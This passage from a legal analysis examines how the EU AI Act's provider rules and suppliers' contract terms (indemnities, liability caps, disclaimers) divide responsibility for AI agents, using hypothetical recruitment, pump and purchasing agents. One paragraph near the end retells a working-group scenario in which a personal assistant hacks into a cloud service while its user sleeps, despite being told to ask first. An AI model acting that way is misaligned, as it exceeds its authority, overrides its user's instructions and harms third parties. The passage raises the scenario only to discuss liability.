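A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. This needs no technical change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that connects to a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a shortlist. The company is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool. Schnurr wrote this paper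 and a companion for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels.

Article 25 has a separate rule for products such as machines. If a manufacturer sells a high-risk safety component with its product and under its own name, the manufacturer is the component's provider.

Once one of the three changes has happened, the newcomer takes on all the duties in Article 16 for that system. The original provider is no longer its provider but must still help the new one. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026 and specified what this help includes. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider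 targeted access for testing and validation. It can still protect its trade secrets.

A company owes the new provider no documents or cooperation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable from the point of view of a software company that never wanted to be involved in recruitment, but it means that a customer who ignores the restriction takes on a provider's full duties without the information needed to perform them. Schnurr adds that the Act does not seem to require the customer to tell the original provider about the change, and that a company serving many customers through an API may be unable to find out for itself.

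The second of the three changes, substantial modification, is the hardest to recognise. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, which the vendor has assessed for that use. The retailer's staff later use it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is less clear whether the retailer has substantially modified the system if it only extends it to all its job vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or uses the vendor's own settings to change the scoring weights. Any of these could affect who gets an interview.

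A vendor can influence whether a later change counts as substantial by assessing a wide range of possible changes at the start, because changes it has foreseen and planned for do not count. A broad first assessment costs the vendor more but saves its customers from repeating the work, so the vendor's choice partly determines who pays for later compliance.

### Changing the model itself

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The guidelines are not binding, but DLA Piper's *European Commission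 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats them as a valuable sign of how regulators are likely to apply the law.

Very few agent builders will reach the threshold. Suppose the maker of the recruitment agent fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on old job applications that come to 10 million tokens (fragments of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

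*6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations*

Even the lowest version of the threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, is more than 5,000 times as high. A company that exceeds the threshold does not have to document the whole model again, because a recital to the Act limits its duties to the modification.

The threshold is useful because it gives companies a figure they can check, but it measures training effort rather than the effect of a change. Connecting an agent to a payment system or a company's email requires no training, yet it can change what the agent is able to damage far more than training does. The rules on models do not cover such a change, and the rules on systems may cover it only if the system is high-risk.

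### Agreements with suppliers of tools and components

Most companies that contribute to an agent will never become its provider, but Article 25(4) imposes a duty on some of them. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added the word "model", so a model developer can no longer argue that the paragraph covers only tools and other parts.

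For the recruitment agent, the certificate service might agree to disclose how often it confuses applicants with similar names, and to give notice before changing its matching method. The provider could then warn deployers, or have a person check the doubtful cases. Article 25(4) thus requires private companies to write down duties to each other that they might otherwise have left unwritten. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

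The paragraph exempts anyone who makes a tool, service, process or component, other than a general-purpose model, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. This draws odd lines between an agent's suppliers. A volunteer who publishes an open-source connector between agents and the certificate service has no duty to make an agreement, but the company that runs the service does. A web service does not qualify as open-source just because it is free to use.

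That last point is a problem for agents, which often choose a service while running. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), the companion CERRE paper, gives the example of an agent that calls an online search engine. The search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its results, and the system's provider can hardly negotiate a written agreement with it. Yet the results affect what the agent does. It is still unsettled whether Article 25(4) applies to such services.

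Having many suppliers is another difficulty, because Article 25(4) seems to call for a separate agreement between the provider and each one. An agent may combine several models and data sources that another company has already assembled, and the provider may not know where they all came from. Schnurr proposes that information follow existing contracts instead, so the provider would ask its direct suppliers and they would ask theirs. He would apply Article 25(4) only to a supplier that has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

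Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had marketed their product for such a use or knew about it and accepted it. A provider could ask only for information it needs to meet a particular obligation, and could ask for more where the supplier's part has more influence on the risk. Suppliers would publish harmless facts and share sensitive ones in confidence. They might give the most sensitive facts to a trusted third party or a regulator, but Schnurr accepts that the Act's present wording provides no independent legal basis for either.

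These proposals would make Article 25(4) workable but would also relieve many large technology companies of duties. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes both papers, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. Under his reading, the search company would owe the recruitment agent's provider nothing. The provider would have to test the search results itself or restrict the agent to services with which it has a contract. Such a restriction seems reasonable for an agent that helps decide who gets a job. It would be harder to justify for a low-risk research assistant, to which Article 25(4) does not apply.

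A chain of contracts can also fail partway along. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely does not specify what a direct supplier may demand from its own suppliers, and he asks for guidance on this. A model developer with a strong market position may refuse such demands.

### Agents that change after release

The Act does not mention agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that it does not need to, because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them. Nannini and colleagues agree about the definition of a system. It includes "varying levels of autonomy", possible adaptation after release and an influence on physical or virtual environments, and an agent has all of these. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary, and it has invited tenders for work on evaluating their safety and security.

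Critics mostly accept that the Act covers agents but argue that it fits them badly. *Regulating AI Agents* identifies three assumptions behind the Act: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that separate parties have clearly separate roles. Each assumption can be less reliable for an agent.

**A tool added after release.** Suppose the landscaping firm connects the recruitment agent, a month after buying it, to a service that searches applicants' social media. Schnurr lists adding external tools among the changes that can alter a system's risks, and this one introduces a new kind of personal information and new possibilities for bias. If the original provider did not plan for it, the firm has probably made a substantial modification. If so, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, set up a quality management system and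 do everything else that Article 16 requires. If the provider had added the tool in an update, it would have had to carry out the new assessment itself.

This sensibly puts the duty on whoever made the change, since that party could have decided against it. But an office worker may be able to connect a new tool in five minutes, and the firm may get no warning that this will make it a provider. The system's original provider could prevent this by listing the tools it has assessed and blocking the rest, though the Act does not clearly require it to.

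**A general agent put to a high-risk use.** Suppose the firm has no recruitment agent, only a general office agent that writes letters and keeps the diary. The assistant first asks it to summarise the CVs, then to compare the applicants' experience in a table, and finally to say which five to interview. Schnurr considers similar requests from personnel staff and finds it unclear when the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and comparing applicants comes close to profiling.

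The answer depends partly on how the company that made the office agent describes its uses. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses throughout the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the maker advertises the agent for help with hiring, it is the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the landscaping firm is only a deployer. If the maker has excluded hiring everywhere, the firm may become the provider when it lets the agent choose the five applicants, and the maker owes it no cooperation.

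Whether a software company or a landscaping firm has to carry out the conformity assessment can depend on how the maker words its sales material. The draft guidelines at least stop the maker from taking contradictory positions. They do not help the landscaping firm much, since it has neither the staff nor the documents to assess a general-purpose agent. A threshold that is too low would also turn many ordinary employers into providers, an objection Schnurr makes as well.

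The case is harder still if no person chose the high-risk use. The firm might tell its office agent to fill the vacancy by Friday, and the agent might itself decide to rank the applicants. Article 25 refers to someone who modifies the intended purpose. Schnurr doubts that the article suits a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and asks the AI Office to say how it would divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation using it. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* that the draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This helps to classify the agent but does not settle who the provider is.

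An agent with a memory can start to behave differently even if nobody has changed its software. Suppose the recruitment agent records which applicants the firm's manager rejects, finds that many of them live far away, and begins to rank distant applicants lower. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that goes on learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. The provider might have planned for the agent to learn the manager's preferences, but it would need to have set limits on that learning and to have a way to detect when the agent had exceeded them.

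Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This seems sound, because a provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed cannot show that it is still the agent it assessed. But the conclusion covers only untraceable drift, which a provider can guard against by freezing the model version, limiting or resetting the memory, recording each change and repeating its tests at intervals. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the recruitment agent, this would at least bring the memory of past rejections to someone's attention.

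Drift can also come from another company's product. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, which advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it in a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, and the other two systems may be working outside the range their providers tested. The combination may have become more dangerous even if no provider has made a substantial modification to its own system.

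Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of small changes to one system adds up to a substantial one. He also wants published criteria and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like the existing ones for software in medical devices. Periodic review would suit agents, although it would come too late for anyone the agent had rejected before the review. It would not solve the hospital's problem unless someone had the job of reviewing the systems together.

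Even when an agent stays the same, a provider may struggle to describe how well it works. The Act requires providers to declare a level of accuracy, which presupposes right and wrong answers. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no decision is unambiguously correct. Agents also do some tasks well and others badly, which a single accuracy figure would not show. When Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, the agent found suppliers and managed the stock, but sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

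The paper also criticizes the Act more generally for relying on disclosure by providers to deal with responsibility that many companies share. The recruitment agent partly supports this criticism, since accurate documents about each part can still miss a fault in how the parts work together. But the Act also requires the system's provider to test the combined product and monitor it after release. These duties fit the problem well, as long as the agent on the market is still the one the provider tested.

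### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The dates for enforcement against model providers and for older models come from the European Commission's *Guidelines GPAI providers* page.

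| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas, including recruitment |
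| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

On 6 December 2026, the developer of the model inside the recruitment agent already has duties that the Commission can enforce. The agent's provider and the landscaping firm have almost another year before theirs begin. Article 25 is in the same chapter as the other high-risk rules, so its provisions on the transfer of provider duties and written agreements with suppliers also do not apply until then.

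Companies preparing for those dates have only part of the guidance they need. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline for comments. The AI Office was still developing its guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain in June, when CERRE published Schnurr's proposals. Those guidelines should explain when adding a tool makes a deployer the provider.

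The standards are further behind. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Standards are useful to providers because the Act presumes that a system which meets one complies with the corresponding requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* says that the Code of Practice for models carries a similar presumption, but the Parliament's research service says that only harmonised standards do. The research service's reading is better, because Article 53 lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the presumption for standards.

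### Fines and complaints

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of the rules on systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A provider or deployer that neglects its duties for a high-risk system can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the landscaping firm has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000. Providers of general-purpose models also face a maximum of €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

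The Commission has drafted a procedure for fining model providers. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit, up to a maximum of ten years, so a developer would not escape a fine simply because an investigation takes more than five years.

The consequences for a company that refuses to cooperate under Article 25 are less certain. The original Act did not include breaches of that article among those that carry the €15 million fine. While the EU was negotiating the Omnibus, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to make such breaches punishable and to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models. Without a penalty, a provider whose supplier will not share information has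 little leverage except the threat to buy from someone else.

Authorities can fine a company even if no victim sues, so fines can influence companies that expect to escape lawsuits. But the authorities must first find the breach, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that governments are struggling to pay for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents.

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, and a company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. If a decision made using a high-risk system significantly affects someone, the deployer may also have to explain to that person what role the system played. A rejected applicant could use these rights to learn how the agent ranked her and to ask the authorities to investigate.

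If the authority agrees with her, it can order the companies to correct the agent and can fine them, but she receives none of the money. The Act gives her no right to claim damages. It leaves existing rights to compensation unchanged, so she would have to claim under another law, such as the rules on discrimination, where the breach might serve as evidence. The owner of the garden wall is worse off under the Act than the applicant, because the agent that ordered the gravel was not high-risk and its provider and deployer probably broke none of the Act's rules.

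## Contracts: usage rules, indemnities, disclaimers and liability caps

The AI Act did not require the landscaping firm to supervise its agent's gravel order, but the firm's contract with its supplier probably did. A business that subscribes to an agent normally accepts standard terms that set out how it must use the product and how much of any later loss the supplier will bear. These terms apply even to agents that the AI Act leaves almost unregulated, but they bind only the parties that agreed to them.

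### Duties that come with a subscription

Under the section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for what it does. The customer must provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions. If the agent buys things, the customer must monitor its accounts and promptly report any errors to the bank or payment provider. A firm that let an agent place a large order without any check would probably be in breach.

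Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether the model's output suits the customer's purpose, including whether a person should review it, and to warn its own users to check any facts. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers a coding agent, also leaves review to the customer. It disclaims all liability for the consequences if the customer accepts faulty output or fails to review it.

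Suppliers also forbid certain uses. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic added a section on agents to its usage policy, effective 15 September 2025. By October 2026, Google Cloud had extended its restrictions to cover AI agents expressly, according to *Google Cloud Terms* by ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' terms. Google's customers may not use agents for high-risk activities, for example, or to mine cryptocurrency without approval. In June 2026, Microsoft applied its AI code of conduct to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, notes that this includes models made by other companies.

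A supplier can enforce these rules without going to court. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, can suspend customers that break their usage policies. But the supplier may not know about a breach, and it has a reason to overlook minor ones because the customer is paying it. It also has little reason to enforce the landscaping firm's promises for the benefit of the garden wall's owner.

Suppliers accept fewer duties of their own. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI promised to follow its published security measures and to show customers its latest audit reports once a year on request. The written agreements that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires will add to suppliers' duties, but only for high-risk systems.

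### Which claims the supplier covers

Model developers offer their business customers indemnities, but mainly for intellectual property claims. If someone sues a customer, alleging that the model's output copies a protected work, the developer will defend the case and pay the damages. The developer does not offer this protection if an agent orders the wrong goods.

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms. OpenAI's current Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows no change up to its last check in October. The table marks any details from the May 2025 version. Anthropic's commercial terms date from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* add rules for trial features.

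| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual-property claims about the service and, for API and enterprise customers, its output | Intellectual-property claims about paid use of the service, its training data and its output |
| Claims the customer covers | Claims related to its content, its applications or its use of the service in breach of the agreement (May 2025) | Claims related to its inputs and data, or to use that breaks the usage policy and certain other rules |
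| Promise about performance | The service will match its documentation in all material respects (May 2025) | None: the service comes "as is" |
| Liability cap | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and unpaid fees | Indemnities |
| Trial features | No indemnity, and no liability at all (May 2025) | No indemnity, and liability of at most $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less |
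| Outside tools | Customers use third-party apps at their own risk | Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises look similar, but their customers' promises differ. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement classes an agent that a system provider builds on its API as a "Customer Application". The provider must therefore indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the agent, which could include a claim for a flooded building. Anthropic's customers promise less on paper, covering claims about their inputs and forbidden uses, although a developer could argue that almost everything an agent does is related to its inputs.

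Developers have some reason to cover intellectual-property claims and refuse the rest. The developer chose the training data, and the risk that the model reproduces some of it is similar for every customer. The damage an agent might do varies much more, depending on whether the customer connects it to a calendar or to a set of pumps. But this doesn't justify leaving customers with losses caused by a fault in the model, which they can't see or correct.

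Google and Microsoft also attach intellectual-property cover to particular products. Google Cloud (2026) lists the services that its generative-AI indemnity covers. The 22 April version, since replaced, included tools for building agents that search or hold conversations. It also included the API of Google's agent platform, but that entry listed only Google's own models, such as Gemini, so a company that ran another developer's model through the API could not rely on it.

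Microsoft's equivalent is its Customer Copyright Commitment. In July 2025, the company extended it to Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, on condition that customers took specified precautions and could prove it if a claim arose, as schneider.im's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Copyright Protection with Conditions* explains. SAMexpert found that Microsoft removed Copilot Studio's designation as a covered product in June 2026 without announcing it. A business that had chosen the product partly for this protection might not have noticed the change.

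Survey figures suggest that developers' caps are typical of the industry and that their indemnities are better than average. The website stateofai.pages.dev, citing the contract-analysis company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, reports that 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability in March 2025. Only 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual-property claims, and 17% of contracts promised that the product would match its documentation. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are second-hand and the same page attributes to Anthropic's commercial terms a cap that now appears in its consumer terms.

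ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) reports similar clauses on 281 of the 343 platforms it monitors. But the sample includes retailers and health services, and the examples range from full disclaimers to narrow exceptions, so the count is weak evidence about AI suppliers.

### A copyright claim from notice to payment

Suppose the landscaping firm has a business subscription to Anthropic's Claude and asks it to write a planting guide for customers. A garden designer decides that the guide copies her book and sues the firm for €30,000.

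The firm must notify Anthropic promptly and in writing. If it waits until it has nearly lost the case, and the delay seriously harms the defence, Anthropic no longer has to help. Once Anthropic accepts the claim, it chooses the lawyers, decides the strategy and negotiates any settlement. The firm must cooperate, such as by handing over its prompts and drafts. The firm can refuse a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation, such as submitting future guides to the designer for approval, but it must not refuse unreasonably.

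Several exclusions depend on how the firm produced the guide. Anthropic does not have to cover a claim to the extent that the claim arises from the firm's input, its changes to the output, or a use that the firm should have known was infringing. If an employee pasted a chapter of the book into the prompt, the firm will probably have to pay for the resulting claim itself.

Anthropic also does not cover claims that arise from combining its service or output with technology or content from elsewhere, and OpenAI has a similar exclusion. This matters especially for agents because they work by combining a model with outside tools. If the agent found the designer's text through another company's search service and copied it into the guide, Anthropic could argue that the claim arises from that combination. The firm would have a stronger case for coverage if the model had reproduced the passage from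 its training data without any tool, but it may need good logs to prove this.

If no exclusion applies and the designer wins, Anthropic pays the full €30,000, even if the firm paid only €2,000 in fees that year, because the liability cap does not limit indemnities. Anthropic also pays any settlement it has approved. It has not promised to cover a settlement the firm makes on its own.

The two sides may disagree about whether the indemnity applies. Anthropic's terms give them 45 days to resolve the matter informally, after which either can begin arbitration, in Dublin for European customers. The designer's lawsuit may continue in the meantime, and the firm may have to pay for its own defence. A small firm might find it cheaper to settle with the designer than to fight both disputes.

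OpenAI's process is similar, but its customers can also lose their cover by disabling or ignoring the citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides. This gives them a reason to leave those features on, much as a direct duty would. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could also respond to a threatened claim by obtaining the rights it needed or replacing the disputed part of the service. If neither was practicable, it could end the contract and refund any prepaid fees for unused services. A deployer whose business depends on an agent could therefore lose the agent even if it was protected from the lawsuit.

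### A €1,000,000 flood and a €60,000 cap

Most harm that an agent causes will fall outside such an indemnity, so the customer has to make an ordinary claim against its supplier, subject to the liability cap. Suppose the property manager in the earlier pump example pays the system provider €60,000 a year for the agent, under a contract that caps the provider's liability at 12 months' fees. A faulty update makes the agent open a valve it should have closed, the printing works floods, and the manager has to pay its neighbour €1,000,000.

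The manager now claims this money from the provider. Even if the arbitrator finds that the flood was entirely the provider's fault, the most the manager can recover is €60,000:

*€1,000,000 − €60,000 = €940,000*

The manager bears the remaining €940,000. Contracts like this often also exclude indirect or consequential losses, and the provider may argue that compensation paid to a neighbour is an indirect loss. If the arbitrator agrees, the manager recovers nothing.

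The cap also weakens the provider's incentive to prevent the flood. The €6,000 safety check, which cuts the annual chance of a flood by two percentage points, would save the provider €20,000 a year if it bore the whole loss. With the cap, the check saves it only 2% of €60,000, or €1,200, so it has no financial reason to add the check unless customers demand it. The manager would save the other €18,800 and would be willing to pay €6,000 for the check, but only if it knows that the check is possible and how well it works.

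A year's fees are also a poor measure of how much damage an agent could do. The subscription price may depend on the number of buildings or users, while the possible damage depends on what is next door. If a competitor sold an equally risky pump agent for €6,000 a year, a cap of one year's fees would leave its customers with €994,000 of the same €1 million loss.

The exceptions to a cap can therefore matter more than the cap itself. OpenAI's business terms do not cap liability for gross negligence, which is considerably worse than ordinary carelessness. If the manager's contract had the same exception, the manager would have good reason to look for messages showing that the provider knew about the valve fault and released the update anyway. Anthropic's terms contain no exception for gross negligence, although their cap applies only as far as the law permits.

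The printing works never agreed to the cap, so it can still sue the system provider for the full amount. Suppose instead that the fault was in the underlying model and the printing works sues the model developer, which has to pay €1,000,000. If the developer used terms like OpenAI's from May 2025, the system provider promised to cover claims related to its application, without a cap. The provider might then owe the developer the whole €1,000,000, although it would have owed the manager only €60,000.

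Some courts, including those in England and California, are reluctant to let a company use an indemnity to pass on the cost of its own negligence unless the wording is clear. But the provider would still have to contest the indemnity, and most companies that accept standard terms have probably not considered what they would owe if the victim sued another party instead.

### Consumers and free software

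An individual who uses an agent at home usually has weaker contractual rights than a business. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (in force since 8 October 2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning things Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating software. Anthropic warns that Actions may contain errors or not work as the user intended. It excludes liability for all kinds of damages and caps any liability that remains at the user's payments over six months or $100, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, the cap is $120.

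Consumers also agree to cover more claims than businesses do. A business customer covers claims related to its inputs or its breaches of certain rules, while a consumer must cover any claim related to using the service or its Actions. If a homeowner's agent had sent the gravel to Mill Lane and the owner of the wall had sued Anthropic, Anthropic could have asked the homeowner to reimburse it. The homeowner receives no indemnity for intellectual-property claims in return. These terms are hard to justify, since a homeowner is less able than a company to understand the risk, reduce it or pay for it.

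The terms that apply depend on the subscription, not the task. Anthropic supplies the same coding agent, Claude Code, under consumer terms to people with individual plans and under commercial terms to those who use a team plan or the API. A freelance programmer with an individual plan may therefore have much less protection than an employee who does the same work for a client.

OpenAI distinguishes between private and business users even within its general terms. One clause requires businesses and organisations to indemnify OpenAI as far as the law allows (ConductAtlas, 2026). OpenAI's EU terms cap its liability to business users in Europe at a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater (quoted in ConductAtlas, 2026).

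Users of open-source tools may have no one to claim against under a contract. Two of the most common licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, supply software "as is" and exclude the authors' liability for damage as far as the law allows. The Apache licence lets a company that redistributes the software sell its own warranty or indemnity, but the company must then protect the original authors against any resulting claims. A system provider that builds a free connector into its agent therefore takes on the risk of faults in the connector, unless it pays someone else for a warranty or indemnity.

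These disclaimers are easier to justify than those of a company that charges €60,000 a year, because a volunteer earns nothing from the connector, usually doesn't know who uses it, and might not publish it at all if he could lose his house over one bug. The system provider can inspect the code, test it and include the risk in its prices. But it will do so only if it expects to bear some of the loss, and its contract with the deployer may pass most of that loss on.

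### What contracts do well

Contracts let companies settle small but important details that legislators could hardly anticipate. IMDA's working group imagined a company whose agent buys goods all week, while an employee reviews the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within seven days. A mistake would then cost little, and nobody would have to prove why the agent made it.

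The landscaping firm could have made a similar agreement with the builders' merchant. The merchant knows when its lorries leave, and the firm knows when the office assistant checks the orders, so they could have agreed on a right to cancel before loading. This would have cost them almost nothing and might have saved the wall. Legislators don't know enough about the gravel trade to write such a rule, and a court would consider the matter only after the accident.

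The group agreed that contracts are an effective and efficient way for the parties behind an agent to define their duties and divide the risk in advance. Contracts are attractive in large part because they provide certainty. A supplier that knows its maximum loss can set a price, and a deployer that knows it will bear any loss above €60,000 can take precautions, reduce the agent's permissions or buy insurance. Anthropic tells consumers that it would not offer the service without its limits on liability. This may be partly a negotiating position, but a developer with millions of users would struggle to set a price if each user could connect its model to something capable of causing €1,000,000 of damage.

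These arguments are strongest when both sides understand the risk and can negotiate. The property manager could pay the system provider to add the safety check, or ask for a cap of €500,000, which would give the provider a direct reason to find further faults. But a landscaping firm that accepts its supplier's terms with one click cannot negotiate either.

### Where the promises stop

Contracts give the victim very little. Because of privity, the printing works cannot demand the safety check that the provider promised the manager, or collect the €60,000 directly. Its compensation also depends on the manager's ability to pay. If the manager has only €400,000, the printing works still loses at least €540,000, even after the provider has paid its €60,000.

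An indemnity also protects the manager only up to the amount the provider can pay. Suppose the provider agrees to cover floods in full but is a start-up with assets of €200,000. The manager will recover at most that amount, and may have to share it with other creditors, but still owes the printing works €1,000,000. The manager could reduce this risk by requiring the provider to carry insurance. An indemnity that the provider cannot pay may be worse than a liability cap that it can, because the manager may take fewer precautions of its own.

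A liability cap can also stop a provider from recovering everything it has paid its customers when it claims against its own supplier. Suppose a fault in the model makes the pump agent flood ten buildings in the same year, and each flood causes €1,000,000 of damage to a neighbour. Each of the ten managers recovers €60,000 from the system provider, a total of €600,000. The provider then claims against the model developer, but their contract also caps liability at 12 months' fees, and that single cap covers all ten floods. The provider paid the developer €300,000 in fees that year for all its customers together, so it can recover at most €300,000 of the €600,000.

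| Party | Share of the €10,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Model developer, where the fault began | €300,000 |
| System provider | €300,000 |
| Ten property managers | €9,400,000 |

Each contract works as intended, yet the company that made the mistake pays for 3% of the damage. Nobody negotiated this overall result. The managers never saw the contract between the provider and the developer, and the developer may not have known that anybody was using its model to run pumps.

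The contracts may also cover different claims. Anthropic's intellectual-property indemnity protects its customer and the customer's staff, but not the customer's own customers. If the landscaping firm gets its planting guide from a system provider that uses Claude, it has to rely on whatever the provider has promised. If the provider promised nothing, the firm pays the garden designer, even though Anthropic would have covered the provider for a similar claim. A provider that promised to cover every copyright claim, including those that arise from the agent's search tool, would have to pay for the ones that Anthropic excludes.

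These gaps widen when an agent uses outside tools. OpenAI tells customers not to enable an outside app unless they trust the application and have read its terms. The landscaping firm would therefore have to seek any compensation from the address service, under a contract that may also have a low cap. Businesses that supply information to an agent can face similar terms. Under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, merchants indemnify OpenAI, whose liability to them is capped at $1,000.

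A system provider can close some of these gaps by comparing its contracts before it signs them. It can offer customers no more protection than its suppliers give it, or charge for the difference. It also has to watch for changes to its suppliers' terms. Anthropic can update its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protected customers better on one point, because OpenAI could not materially reduce its indemnity for output without a customer's written consent.

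### How far a disclaimer can go

Companies with the most bargaining power can use contracts to pass risks to those with the least. IMDA's group was particularly concerned about consumers, who may understand the risks least and have the least power to avoid them. Its members had different concerns about the disclaimers that suppliers use to pass on risk.

Some in the group saw disclosure as useful because, if a supplier explains the limits of its product, the other parties can decide among themselves who should deal with them. Others feared that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with all of it. They asked whether disclaimers should "stop" at some point, so that a company could not escape responsibility for a bad outcome just by warning that it was possible. The group left this question for further study.

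In the group's main hypothetical case, a woman called Alice uses a personal assistant whose terms make her responsible for its actions and warn that it may sometimes do unexpected things. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class at midnight, and to ask her before it does anything sensitive. When the cloud service that holds her details is unavailable, the assistant hacks into it while she is asleep. The warning was accurate, but Alice could have done little in response except avoid using the product.

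A warning is a fair way to shift responsibility if the user can learn from it what to do differently. "Check the postcode before you approve a delivery" is specific enough, but "agents may behave unexpectedly" is not. The group recognised that specific warnings are hard to write for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list everything it might do. This seems a reason for the supplier to keep more of the risk, since it chose to sell a product whose dangers it could not describe. The group thought that, for now, suppliers should explain an agent's abilities and limits in language users understand, and should not exaggerate its reliability and then rely on a sweeping disclaimer.

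Consumer law makes some disclaimers unenforceable. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives similar protection. So a European homeowner might be able to ignore a $100 liability cap or a promise to indemnify the supplier. The landscaping firm could not use these rules because it is a business.

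The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also protects businesses to some extent. A company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can limit liability for other damage caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable. When judging a cap, the court must consider the company's resources for meeting the liability and whether it could have bought insurance. A cap of €60,000 would be easier for a small start-up to defend than for a developer worth billions. Singapore's Act of the same name, based on the British one, also requires an indemnity from a consumer to be reasonable.

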